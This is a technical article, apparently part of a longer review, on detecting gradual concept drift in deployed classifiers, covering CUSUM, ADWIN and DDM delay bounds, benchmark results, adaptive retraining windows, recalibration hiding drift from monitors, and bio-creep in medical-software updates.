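Liang and colleagues work through a mean that grows exponentially and one that decays. A steady slope is a straightforward further case. After i steps the mean has shifted by ri, and for approximately normal noise the expected evidence from that step is (ri)²/(2σ²). Adding up n steps gives about r²n³/(6σ²). The evidence grows with the cube of time, because there are more observations and each of them is more telling than the last. It reaches ln A after

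n = (6σ² ln A / r²)<sup>1/3</sup>

If the detector is allowed one false alarm per 100,000 predictions, n is about 4,000 in the running example. By then the error rate is 14%, and the classifier has made about 80 excess errors (rn²/2).

This is the same formula as ADWIN's, with 6 in place of 27/4 and ln A in place of L. If the logarithms were equal, ADWIN would be only 4% slower than the optimum, even though it uses no information about the shape of the drift. Most of its actual disadvantage comes from having only 10,000 stable predictions for comparison.

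A stricter false-alarm budget also adds little delay on a slope. Tightening it by squaring A, from 100,000 to ten billion, doubles the delay for a sudden jump but lengthens it by only 26% for a slope. For exponential growth, Liang and colleagues found that the delay depends on the logarithm of ln A, so the budget hardly affects it.

The delay can be shorter than 4,000 predictions. CUSUM with a fixed baseline detects the drift after about 3,700, with false alarms only about a quarter as often. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes the limit of very rare false alarms. Liang and colleagues prove that a threshold of ln A is high enough to keep false alarms within the allowed rate, but it is higher than necessary on a slow drift. Many neighbouring starting points fit the data almost equally well, so the monitor has far fewer separate chances of a false alarm than there are predictions.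 The formula is most useful for showing how the delay changes with r and σ.

It also assumes more knowledge than an operator usually has. After 10,000 stable predictions, the baseline is uncertain by about 0.3 points, which is small compared with a four-point rise but not with a half-point rise. Even with a known path, the procedure that attains the bound takes more computation than CUSUM, because it has to score each possible starting point within a recent window that is longer than the delay. Liang and colleagues use a stream of three numbers, 1, 0 and 10, to show why a single running total is not enough. After the second number, the best estimate is that the change began there. After the third, the estimate moves back to the first, whose value a running total would already have discarded.

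If the path is unknown, one answer is to prepare for the least favourable one. Hou, Oleyaeimotlagh and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes*, prove that under certain conditions a test designed for the weakest change in a family is the best choice for the family as a whole. For normal data and a minimum shift that stays constant, that test is CUSUM with a tolerance of half the shift. A tolerance of 0.005 thus suits any change of at least one percentage point. A slope does not belong to that family at first, since it starts from zero, and the running example spends its first 1,000 predictions below the minimum. (Tests designed specifically for trends come later.)

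### Changes that fade

A change may also shrink after it begins, and some changes shrink too fast to detect reliably. Liang and colleagues require the total evidence to grow faster than the logarithm of time. It does so if the evidence from step n shrinks more slowly than 1/n, but not if it shrinks like 1/n. For normally distributed data, the evidence depends on the square of the shift, so the shift must shrink more slowly than 1/√n.

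For example, suppose the error rate jumps from 10% to 20%, and the ten-point excess then fades in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of predictions since the jump. The expected evidence of drift after n predictions is only about 0.056 × ln n, or 0.8 after a million predictions. With a false-alarm limit of one in 100,000, the detector needs evidence of about 11.5 to raise an alarm. Reaching that threshold would take some 10<sup>90</sup> predictions, so false alarms would come long before a true one. The number of excess errors grows like 0.2√n, without limit, reaching 200 after a million predictions and 2,000 after a hundred million.

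The condition concerns the long run, so a change that violates it by eventually fading can still be easy to detect while it is growing. Liang and colleagues monitored new COVID-19 cases in New York City and two US counties from mid-June 2021. Every wave eventually subsides, which violates their condition, but they expected their method to work if it raised the alarm while cases were still rising. In all three places, the statistic crossed its threshold around late July.

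### Slower drifts cause more errors before the alarm

The formula for the best delay also gives the size of the drift at the alarm and the number of excess errors by then:

rise at the alarm = (6σ² ln A · r)<sup>1/3</sup>

excess errors = ½ (6σ² ln A)<sup>2/3</sup> / r<sup>1/3</sup>

As r falls, the error rate rises less before the alarm, but more excess errors build up. If the drift is 1,000 times slower, the delay grows from 4,000 predictions to about 400,000. The error rate at the alarm is then 10.4% instead of 14%, but the excess errors number about 780 instead of 80.

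This comparison means little unless the false-alarm rate is also lower. At one false alarm per 100,000 predictions, about four would occur while the operator waited for the real alarm, and a rule that raised an alarm every 100,000 predictions regardless of the data would have a shorter delay. At one false alarm per ten million predictions, there are about 98 excess errors for the running example and 980 for the slower drift, which is still a ratio of ten.

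Whether the slower drift is worse depends on how much harm an error does and who bears it. In the running example, the classifier makes one excess error per 50 predictions before the alarm, while under the slower drift it makes one per 500, so someone who uses it for a short time is better off with the slower drift. But an operator who has to compensate every wrongly rejected customer pays ten times as much in total under the slower drift.

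Actual detectors do worse on very slow drifts than the formula suggests, because many trigger only after a rise of a fixed size. The table gives average-path figures for both drifts, each after 10,000 stable predictions.

| Detector | Delay, running example | Excess errors | Delay, drift 1,000 times slower | Excess errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two adjacent windows of 1,000 | No alarm | 8,000 by the time the rate reaches 50% | No alarm | 8 million by the time the rate reaches 50% |
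| Fixed window and sliding window of 1,000 | 6,500 | 210 | 6 million | 180,000 |
| CUSUM, fixed baseline, tolerance 0.005 | 3,700 | 67 | 600,000 | 1,800 |
| Page–Hinkley in common software | 4,100 | 84 | 2 million | 20,000 |
| DDM | 4,300 | 92 | 590,000 | 1,700 |
| EDDM | 6,400 | 210 | 2.2 million | 24,000 |
| ADWIN (normal approximation) | 4,600 | 110 | 650,000 | 2,100 |

The fixed and sliding windows need a rise of about six points at either speed, because windows of 1,000 are equally noisy. The delay and the excess errors are therefore both proportional to 1/r. The same is true of EDDM, because it requires a change of a tenth. DDM and ADWIN do better because they average over more data as they wait, which reduces the noise.

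CUSUM's tolerance matters little in the running example, where it accounts for 500 of the 3,700 predictions. In the slower drift it accounts for 500,000 of the 600,000, and the classifier makes 1,250 excess errors before S starts to trend upward. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) analyses a similar choice in general form. It treats any stream whose mean stays at or below a limit as normal, which is one way to allow for sensor drift. The best delay then depends on how far the new data are from the nearest distribution that respects the limit. A slow drift stays within such a limit most of the time, so a monitor with tolerance d allows at least d²/(2r) excess errors. For very slow drifts, this exceeds the optimum by a factor that grows as the drift slows.

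A real run of CUSUM on the slower drift would probably raise an alarm much sooner, but by chance. As the error rate approaches the edge of the tolerance, S tends to fall more slowly, and a random cluster of errors is more likely to push it over the threshold. The mean wait for an alarm falls from over 400,000 predictions in a stable stream to about 120,000 when the error rate has risen by 0.2 points, and to about 28,000 when the rise equals the tolerance. A typical run would raise an alarm within the first 200,000 predictions. But more than a third of runs on a stable stream would also raise one by then, and an operator seeing an error rate of around 10.2% would have little reason to take it seriously.

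### Adapting all the time, without an alarm

An operator can also do without an alarm and keep updating the model on a window of recent data, but must then choose how long the window should be. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) describes how statistical error is large if the window is short, while drift error is large if it reaches far into the past.

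For estimating the current error rate, the calculation is simple. The average of the latest w predictions has a standard deviation of σ/√w, and on a slope it lags behind the current rate by about rw/2. The mean squared error is smallest when

w = (2σ²/r²)<sup>1/3</sup>

In the running example, the best window is about 1,200 predictions long, and the estimate is then typically off by about one percentage point. A shorter window would increase the noise, and a longer one would increase the lag. The typical error never falls below this floor, however long the stream runs, because the old data are out of date by the time new data arrive. The floor is of order r<sup>1/3</sup>, where r is the drift rate. If the drift is 1,000 times slower, the floor is therefore ten times lower, at about 0.1 points, and the best window is 100 times as long.

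At the best window length, the expected difference between two adjacent windows is exactly one standard error. A test that requires a difference of four standard errors will therefore rarely detect the drift that the window length was chosen to track. So a well-tuned adaptive system can follow a large change for years without any comparison of recent data showing anything unusual.

ADWIN's window also scales as r<sup>−2/3</sup>, but it is five to six times longer than the best window for estimation, or more when the error rate gets noisier. ADWIN cuts its window only when it has strong evidence of a change, and by then the lag in its estimate already exceeds the noise. Requiring strong evidence is reasonable for an alarm, but in the running example it makes ADWIN's estimate lag by about four points, while the best window would be off by one.

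*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) gives the lowest worst-case error that any method can achieve on data with k possible outcomes. A stream of errors is the case k = 2. If the distribution can move by up to r per step, this floor is of order (kr)<sup>1/3</sup>, and a method can reach it by using roughly the latest (k/r²)<sup>1/3</sup> observations. The worst case includes drifts that stop or reverse, so the floor applies when it is not known whether the drift will continue. If the drift were known to be linear, a monitor could fit a line and extrapolate, and its error would shrink as data accumulated.

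For a trained classifier, how error grows with drift depends on how noisy the labels are. Let D be the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) studies labels without noise, where r is the probability that the correct label of a random input changes from one step to the next. Without noise, a single mistake is strong evidence against a candidate classifier, so the statistical error from training on the last w examples falls quickly, roughly as D/w. Choosing w to balance this against a drift error of about rw gives an error of order √(Dr). When labels can be noisy in arbitrary ways, the statistical error falls only as √(D/w), and the best achievable excess error is of order (Dr)<sup>1/3</sup>.

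Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, study a case between the two, where each label has some chance, always below one half, of being flipped at random. With unlimited computing time, a learner can still achieve the better rate, r<sup>1/2</sup>. Their fast algorithm for linear classifiers achieves only r<sup>1/3</sup>, but they give evidence that no fast algorithm can do better, based on a widely used conjecture about which statistical problems are computationally hard.

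The operator does not need to know r in advance to apply these results. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm starts with the latest observation and repeatedly doubles the window, stopping when the results from the longer and shorter windows differ by clearly more than chance would explain. Its error is within a constant factor of the error of the best window, although it never estimates the drift. Hanneke and colleagues instead use the longest recent window that some classifier in the class can fit with few mistakes.

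The best window length varies a lot between datasets. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) found that long windows worked best on stationary data, medium ones on arXiv data, and short ones on Dubai housing data. Its adaptive method did about as well as the best fixed window chosen in hindsight. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) reaches the optimal error rates using wavelets, which separate slow movements from fast noise, instead of an explicit window.

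A rough calculation shows how many errors constant adaptation could prevent. Suppose the running example's rise comes from a changing concept, the class of classifiers has D = 10, and the unknown constants in the formulas equal one. Over the 40,000 predictions, a classifier that never changes makes 8,000 excess errors. One that adapts constantly makes about 400 if the labels are clean (a steady excess rate of 1%) and about 1,900 if they are noisy (4.6%). If the same drift is spread over 40 million predictions, the excess rate with noisy labels falls to 0.46%, but the total rises to about 190,000. Constant adaptation reduces errors at both drift speeds, but the slower drift again causes more of them in total.

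## How well do detectors find gradual drift in experiments?

Experiments run actual classifiers on noisy streams instead of calculating delays as in the last section. The experimenters know where the drift begins because they created it or have a record of it. In two large benchmarks from 2026, gradual drift was generally harder to detect than abrupt drift. The results depend heavily on the scoring rules, though, and some detectors with near-perfect detection rates did no better than alarms at random moments would have.

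### Ten detectors on sixteen streams

Iovine and colleagues ran ten detectors on 16 streams. Some were synthetic, and others came from INSECTS, a collection of sensor recordings of flying insects. Since the choice of classifier affects the errors that a detector receives, they used one simple classifier throughout, in nine configurations per stream. It divides the input space into a grid and predicts the class that is most common in the input's cell among the latest W examples.

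An alarm counts as a true detection if it comes within W predictions of the recorded start of a drift. Further alarms within that period carry no penalty, and alarms at any other time are false. The overall score is

score = (share of drifts found) × (1 − share of alarms that are false) × (1 − mean delay / W)

For example, a detector that finds half the drifts, with a quarter of its alarms false and a mean delay of 0.4W, scores 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.225. A detector that finds no drifts scores zero.

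When Iovine and colleagues ranked the streams by difficulty, most gradual streams were at the hard end and most abrupt ones at the easy end. ADWIN found the largest share of drifts but was more prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but were slow. All ten detectors ran with default settings, which probably put some at a disadvantage.

The same paper gives exact figures for a synthetic stream called SINE Gradual. This smaller test used three classifiers: Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic model; a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as examples arrive; and an adaptive Hoeffding tree, which also replaces outdated branches.

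| Classifier | Detector | Share of drifts missed | Mean delay when found | Mean time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 0.4 | 518 | 9,728 |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 0.6 | 2,858 | 91,195 |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 0.7 | 2,689 | 238,456 |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 0.2 | 603 | 6,846 |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 0.4 | 975 | 70,801 |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 0.4 | 711 | 1,408 |
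| Adaptive tree | ADWIN | 0.3 | 405 | 4,365 |
| Adaptive tree | CUSUM | 0.3 | 841 | 28,891 |
| Adaptive tree | DDM | 0.8 | 358 | 23,130 |

ADWIN missed the fewest drifts with Naive Bayes, but it raised false alarms nine times as often as CUSUM and 25 times as often as DDM. The comparison therefore does not show which detector is best at the same false-alarm rate. With the Hoeffding tree, DDM raised a false alarm every 1,408 predictions. Random alarms at that rate would fall within a 1,000-prediction scoring window about half the time, so DDM did little better than chance when it found a little over half the drifts.

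The sample also seems to be very small. The paper gives a combined measure for each row, and all nine values fit a stream with exactly nine drifts. If there were nine, ADWIN missed four with Naive Bayes and CUSUM missed five, a difference of only one drift. DDM missed six of the nine with Naive Bayes but still ranks first on the combined measure, which was already in common use, because its false alarms were so rare. Iovine and colleagues' own score is capped at one, so very rare false alarms can't make up for missed drifts in this way.

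### Drift injected into real data

Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets, with subjects ranging from electricity prices to forest cover. Real data may already contain drifts that nobody has recorded, so they first shuffled each dataset to remove any pattern over time. They then introduced one of four changes at a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through:

- **Label swap:** examples of one class receive the label of another.
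- **Feature permutation:** the input columns change places.
- **Class prior:** some examples of one class disappear.
- **Feature filtering:** examples with a high value of one input disappear.

In the gradual version, the probability that the change applies to an example rises steadily from zero to one over 500 to 2,500 examples, depending on the dataset. A Hoeffding tree learned from the stream throughout. Each combination of dataset and change had 50 trials.

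Cerqueira and colleagues measured precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of drifts found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. To tune a detector for one dataset, they tried 30 random settings on the other six and kept the one with the best F1, so that no detector gained an advantage by being tuned on its own test data.

Most detectors had a lower median F1 for gradual drift than for abrupt drift. The table shows the published precision and recall, averaged over the four types of change.

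| Detector | Recall, abrupt | Recall, gradual | Precision, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| STEPD | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| ABCD | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| ADWIN | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| CUSUM | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Page–Hinkley | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| DDM | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| RDDM | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| GMA | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

RDDM (a variant of DDM) and GMA (which gives recent errors more weight) detected almost every gradual drift because they raised alarms so often that at least one nearly always fell within the scoring window. That window covers the whole transition and an equally long period after it, about 11% of the stream when averaged over the seven datasets. About 11% of randomly timed alarms would therefore count as correct, but only 7% of the alarms from RDDM and GMA did. Frequent alarms and the long window probably also explain DDM's surprising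 rise in recall, from 0.19 for abrupt drift to 0.81 for gradual drift, since its precision was no better.

SEED and STEPD were most consistently among the best detectors. SEED compares older and newer parts of a window, much as ADWIN does, and STEPD compares recent accuracy with earlier accuracy. About a fifth of their alarms for gradual drift were correct, twice the rate expected by chance. They did best on permuted features and swapped labels. For gradual feature filtering, they found only 19% of the drifts. GMA had the best average F1 rank there, even though 93% of its alarms were false.

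ABCD, which can monitor either errors or inputs, ranked best on false alarms among the detectors with competitive F1 scores. The version that monitors inputs found 76% of the gradual feature permutations, with a precision of 0.66, but it found no label swaps because these leave the inputs unchanged.

Tuning improved the median F1 of most detectors, though not SEED's, and helped more with abrupt drift than with gradual drift. STEPD owed much of its success to tuning. Page–Hinkley did badly with or without it, and the classifier seems to have been at least partly responsible. On the electricity data with swapped labels, its F1 was 0.02 with the Hoeffding tree but 0.78 with OzaBoost, which combines many models. Cerqueira and colleagues, who report these results, attribute Page–Hinkley's poor performance to fundamental limitations.

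The finding that gradual drift is harder to detect also has an exception. On three kinds of synthetic stream, almost every detector had a higher F1 for gradual drift than for abrupt drift. On the SEA streams, for example, ADWIN's F1 was 0.54 for gradual drift and 0.04 for abrupt drift. The longer scoring window for gradual drift may explain part of the difference.

Gradual drift can be harder to detect even though it eventually does as much damage as abrupt drift. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) compared abrupt, gradual and incremental drifts that ended in the same concept. A classifier that never updated lost 0.25 to 0.26 of its specificity, the share of negative cases it labels correctly, under all three. Incremental drift had appeared to do the most damage in one earlier run, but it did not in any of 200 repetitions with different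 random seeds.

### What became of the early claims

The original test of DDM gave a mixed result for gradual drift. Gama and colleagues compared the final error rates of three kinds of model with and without drift detection on CIRCLES, the only dataset labelled gradual. DDM cut the decision tree's error rate from 20.5% to 10.9%, but the neural network's fell only from 23.3% to 22.5%. The error rate of the perceptron, a simple linear classifier, rose slightly from 41.0% to 41.3%. On SINE1, a dataset with an abrupt change, DDM cut the neural network's error rate from 48.9% to 1.9%.

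EDDM's designers intended it to detect gradual drift earlier. Minato, Popineau and colleagues tested it in *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) on simulated financial data with transitions of 100 to 1,000 steps. With an ordinary Hoeffding tree as the classifier, EDDM found 882 of 1,080 drifts and Page–Hinkley found 932. EDDM was also the slowest of the three detectors compared, with a mean delay of 37 to 40 steps, against 22 to 23 for Page–Hinkley and 13 to 18 for ADWIN. The classifier made no errors before the drift in these tests, which makes a change much easier to detect than when the error rate starts at 10%.

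False alarms are a more serious problem for EDDM. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) compared several detectors with a new monitor on streams of 20,000 examples, some with a sudden change halfway and some with no change. At default settings, EDDM raised a false alarm in every run, DDM in 65%, ADWIN in 18% and Page–Hinkley in 13%.

Oda then looked for settings that gave no false alarms on stable streams, but found none for EDDM or DDM. Page–Hinkley avoided false alarms only with a threshold so high that it missed every change in the SEA streams, while ADWIN missed 60% of them. The changes in these experiments were sudden, so they don't measure how well EDDM detects slow drift. But a detector that raises false alarms on every stable stream is of little use for slow drift either, because an operator can't tell which alarms to take seriously.

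### Most "gradual" drifts in benchmarks are fast

The drift in the running example takes 40,000 predictions, 16 times as long as the slowest transition in Cerqueira and colleagues' benchmark. Three of their seven datasets contain fewer than 20,000 examples, too few for a drift that slow. Other tests use shorter transitions. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) uses an "incremental" drift that builds up over 30 steps.

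Longer streams alone would not solve this, because the two benchmarks' scoring rules fail in opposite ways when a drift is very slow. Iovine and colleagues' scoring window ends W predictions after the drift begins. With W = 2,000, CUSUM's alarm after 3,700 predictions in the running example would count as a false alarm, and the drift as missed.

Cerqueira and colleagues' rule has the opposite problem because it can count a false alarm as a correct detection. In the running example, their scoring window would cover the whole transition plus their longest allowance of 2,500 predictions afterwards, or 42,500 predictions in total. A detector that compares two adjacent windows of 500 predictions, with a threshold of three standard errors, raises a false alarm about once every 30,000 predictions on a stable stream. It would therefore be credited with a correct detection about three times in four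 even if the error rate had never changed.

Some studies leave out the drifts that are hardest to score. Cerqueira and colleagues did not test incremental drift. Minato and colleagues excluded an incremental INSECTS stream because it had no clear drift boundaries to match alarms against. They did include a gradual INSECTS stream with a single transition. Page–Hinkley, again with an ordinary Hoeffding tree, raised seven alarms for that transition, and only one alarm counted as correct.

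The calculations in the last section are therefore still the best available guide to the delay for a drift as slow as the one in the running example. A better experiment would count excess errors from the start of the drift and run every detector with the same false-alarm budget. It would also include matching streams with no drift, to show how many detections were due to chance.

### Real streams with unknown drifts

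Researchers usually don't know when drift occurred in real data kept in its original order, so they often measure the model's accuracy instead. Gama and colleagues did this with electricity prices from New South Wales between May 1996 and December 1998. The market expanded into neighbouring areas during that time, which could have made old data less useful.

One experiment used DDM to choose how much recent data to train a decision tree on. The tree had an error rate of 10.4% on the final day, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained on all the data and 12.5% for one trained on the last year. The 10.4% matched the best result from an exhaustive search over starting weeks, so DDM chose useful training data. But because nobody knew when the market had changed, the experiment does not show whether any alarm came early or late.

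More alarms do not necessarily make a model more accurate. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* includes a case study of flight delay predictions. A detector called HDDM-W raised 36 alarms at its usual threshold, and the classifier's accuracy was 48.6%. When an algorithm adjusted the threshold according to how well the model performed after each alarm, the detector raised only three alarms and accuracy rose to 58.3%.

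Accuracy can also be high when a detector's alarms don't indicate real drift. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (Komorniczak, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Albert Bifet in which rebuilding the classifier at fixed intervals gave better accuracy than using any of the detectors tested. Frequent false alarms can raise accuracy in the same way, because each one triggers a rebuild with newer data.

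Komorniczak's experiments used a simulated detector that raised alarms at random, and each alarm triggered a rebuild of the model. Late alarms harmed accuracy less when drift was gradual or incremental than when it was sudden. Several alarms during one transition could help, although standard measures of detection quality penalise them. This is likely because a model rebuilt early in a transition soon becomes outdated, so rebuilding later or a second time can work better.

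### Perfect detection can reduce accuracy

*Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* proves that perfect detection, with no delay and no false alarms, does not always give the best accuracy. For gradual drift, the proof compares two strategies:

1. A perfect detector notices every small change during the transition. The model starts retraining each time and never has a stable period in which to learn properly.
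2. A late detector leaves the old model in place until the transition is over. The model then retrains once, on data from the new concept.

Suppose the late alarm comes as soon as the transition ends, and the final retraining works equally well under both strategies. Waiting is then better whenever the old model is more accurate on average during the transition than the model that keeps restarting. In the running example, the old model averages 70% accuracy over the 40,000 predictions. If constant restarts kept the other model at 50%, the perfect detector would lead to 8,000 more mistakes than waiting.

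This depends on what happens after an alarm, because a model doesn't have to start again each time. By the last section's rough estimate, adapting constantly would cause far fewer excess errors than waiting until the end of the transition, even with noisy labels. The proof is therefore a good argument against restarting a model after every small change, but a weak one against detecting the drift early. An early alarm can also prompt an operator to investigate the cause without retraining the model.

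The paper's experiments do not establish how often waiting is better under gradual drift, because its synthetic streams change abruptly and the dates of any drifts in its real-world streams of flights, electricity prices and power supply are unknown.

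## How can recalibration hide a drift from the monitor?

Recalibration means updating the model, its outputs or the monitor's reference to fit recent data. An operator has good reason to do this, because constant retraining could prevent most of the running example's 8,000 excess errors. But a monitor measures the gap between new data and a reference, and recalibration can close that gap. If the operator updates the reference, a higher error rate counts as normal. Updating the model instead keeps the measured errors low, so the monitor has little to detect.

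### A baseline that follows the error rate

A common way to keep a baseline b up to date is an exponential average, which moves a fraction w of the way towards each new outcome x:

b<sub>t</sub> = b<sub>t−1</sub> + w(x<sub>t</sub> − b<sub>t−1</sub>)

The data in this average are about 1/w predictions old. If the error rate rises by r per prediction, the baseline eventually lags it by a constant r/w. Page–Hinkley adds up this gap minus its tolerance d, so if r/w is smaller than d, the statistic has no upward trend, however long the drift lasts. In the running example, with a tolerance of 0.005, this happens for every w above 0.002, or a memory shorter than 500 predictions.

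The same formula limits how much evidence the monitor can collect. Each deviation x − b equals the baseline's next move divided by w, so the deviations add up to the baseline's total rise divided by w. With w = 0.01, a rise of 40 percentage points adds about 40 to the running total, whether it happens suddenly or over 40,000 predictions. But the tolerance subtracts 0.005 per prediction, or 200 over 40,000 predictions. With a threshold of 30, a sudden jump from 10% to 50% triggers an alarm after about 150 predictions, while the gradual rise leaves the statistic well below 30 throughout.

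By then the baseline is 49.9%. An operator who plotted the baseline would see the entire drift, but the alarm rule uses only the gap.

### A baseline that starts afresh

Some operators measure a new baseline at intervals, for example at each retraining, and each new baseline resets the evidence of drift. The expected evidence of a steady slope after n steps is r²n³/(6σ²), so a reset every R steps caps it at r²R³/(6σ²). With R = 1,000, the cap is 0.19 in the running example, but an alarm requires 11.5 if the monitor is set to one false alarm per 100,000 predictions. Doubling R multiplies the cap by eight, to only 1.5. If the original baseline had been kept, the expected evidence would have reached about 12,000 by the time the error rate reached 50%.

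The figure of 0.19 assumes that each new baseline equals the true error rate at the reset. If the operator uses the average of the previous 1,000 predictions, the baseline is already 500 predictions out of date, and the cap rises to about 0.6. That average is also noisy, which makes the evidence less reliable. Even the combined evidence from all 40 periods would not be enough, since it would total less than 8. The error rate therefore reaches 50% without any systematic signal, although an alarm may still occur by chance.

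Keeping old evidence helps more if the standard of comparison also stays the same. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) describes a monitor that does both for a question-answering service. The service returns a set of candidate answers, which counts as a miss if it doesn't include the correct one. The service aims for a 10% miss rate, and the monitor raises an alarm when it has enough evidence that the miss rate exceeds an allowance, which stayed at 17.5% when the model changed. In one experiment, questions from an unfamiliar subject took over after 500 queries, and the operator replaced the model during the run. The new model's miss rate exceeded the allowance in all 200 runs, both when the model was stronger than the old one and when it was weaker. The monitor raised an alarm in 92.5% of the runs with the stronger model and 95.5% of those with the weaker one.

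The allowance can still hide a smaller loss. In a test without drift, the operator switched to a weaker model but set the answer threshold using the old model's scores. The miss rate rose from 8.9% to 15.4%, and the monitor raised no alarm in any of 200 runs.

### Changed data in the reference pool

A reference can also absorb a drift by growing. Conformal test martingales are monitors that test whether new data still resemble the old data without assuming any particular distribution. They work like this:

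1. Reduce each observation to a score, such as the classifier's confidence.
2. Rank the new score among all scores so far, and express the rank as a number between 0 and 1, breaking ties at random.
3. Bet on the rank. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely and no betting strategy can make money on average.
4. Raise an alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α times the starting amount. The chance that this ever happens on a stable stream is at most α.

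The weakness is in the second step. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) explain in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that scores from after a change gradually enter the pool, causing the same test-time contamination as in Page–Hinkley's running mean. According to *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026), the contamination is worst for early changes, because changed data soon make up a large part of the pool.

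Podkopaev and Ramdas found that the martingales cannot detect a change that is present from the first observation, because the stream contains no unchanged data to compare it with. When the change came soon after deployment, the martingales detected it in only a small fraction of 50 runs, even though classification accuracy had fallen by more than ten points. Detection can also be slow when the change comes late. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* gives an example in which the delay grows in proportion to the length of the stable period, because the martingale first has to regain the value it lost during that period.

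Contamination hides a steady drift less than it hides a jump. For a stream of errors, the average rank exceeds 0.5 by half the gap between the current error rate and the pool's. After 10,000 stable predictions and the 40,000 of the running example, the pool's error rate is 26%, so the average rank is 0.62, compared with 0.70 if the pool held only the stable data. The signal is weaker, but it persists while the drift continues. If the error rate then stays at 50% for another 200,000 predictions, the pool's rate reaches 45% and the average rank falls to 0.52. Half the predictions are still wrong, but a monitor that has not raised an alarm by then has little signal left to detect. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, avoid the problem by ranking every new score against the same stored sample.

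### When is it safe to update control limits?

Factory engineers face a similar choice when they set a control chart's limits from a small sample. The limits are inaccurate, and later data could improve them, but only if the process was running normally when those data were collected. *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance* (Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does, 2019) reports simulations of 100,000 charts for each of 16 scenarios. It compares the Shewhart chart, which judges each sample on its own, with CUSUM and the EWMA chart, which uses an exponentially weighted average of the samples.

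The charts started with either 5 or 200 normal samples of five measurements each and updated their limits until they had processed about 2,000 samples. In some scenarios, the process could shift at random and would stay shifted until the chart raised an alarm. Some simulated operators could find the cause of an alarm and remove all the bad data back to the start of the shift. Others had to rely on the chart, so every sample that triggered no alarm went into the new limits.

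With normal data, updating worked very well. A Shewhart chart that began with only five samples ended up as good as one based on 2,000 from the start. Updating was also safe when the operator could trace and remove bad data. For charts that began with 200 samples, the table shows the average number of samples between false alarms when the operator could not do this.

| Chart | No shifts | Small, rare shifts | Large, frequent shifts |
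|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart | 371 | 208 | 371 |
| CUSUM | 346 | 226 | 219 |
| EWMA | 345 | 205 | 44 |

The small shifts were half a standard deviation and began with a probability of 1% per sample. The large ones were three standard deviations and began with a probability of 10%. The Shewhart chart caught nearly every sample with a large shift immediately, so almost no bad data was used to set its limits. It caught only 1.7% of samples with a small shift, compared with 2.8% when the operator could clean the data. CUSUM and EWMA need several samples to react, and the samples they let through in the meantime shifted their limits.

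The contaminated charts raised more false alarms because the process kept returning to normal, and normal samples then looked unusual beside the distorted average. A drift that never reverses would not produce these false alarms, which expose the distortion. Huberts and colleagues recommend updating if the operator knows the reason for each alarm and can trace where the problem began. Slow drift makes both difficult because it may raise no alarm and has no clear starting point.

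### Bio-creep: each version is almost as good as the last

The reference can also be an earlier version of the model. A new drug may win approval by being not much worse than an existing one. If each trial uses the latest approved drug for comparison, small losses can add up, which researchers call bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied whether the same could happen with medical software. The US Food and Drug Administration had until then approved only "locked" algorithms, but it was considering rules that would let companies release updates under a protocol agreed in advance.

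In their simulations, an update was acceptable if neither sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software identifies) nor specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) was more than five points worse, and at least one of them was better. The policies differed in the version they used for comparison:

- **Fixed** never approves an update.
- **Blind** approves every update.
- **Baseline** compares each update with the original version.
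- **Reset** compares each update with the latest approved version.
- **BAC** compares each update with every version approved so far.

Baseline and Reset allowed a 5% chance of error in each test. BAC ("bad approval count") instead limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. It tested an update against the approved versions from oldest to newest and stopped at the first failure. Each group of tests used part of the error budget, which became available again once those tests left the window.

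The first simulation was designed to cause bio-creep. Each proposed update was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. Each update was therefore acceptable, but two in a row left both measures 1.25 points lower. A run had 200 time steps. The first step supplied 200 new patients for testing, and each later step supplied ten more than the one before. In the second simulation, the updates improved for 15 steps and then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten steps. Each simulation had 50 runs.

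| Policy | Updates approved, steady decline | Final specificity / sensitivity, steady decline | Final specificity / sensitivity, alternating quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 78.7% / 78.8% | 69.7% / 69.7% |
| Baseline | 1.2 | 77.8% / 77.9% | 74.9% / 74.9% |
| Reset | 8.9 | 71.9% / 71.5% | 80.1% / 80.1% |
| BAC | 1.0 | 78.1% / 77.8% | 79.9% / 79.9% |

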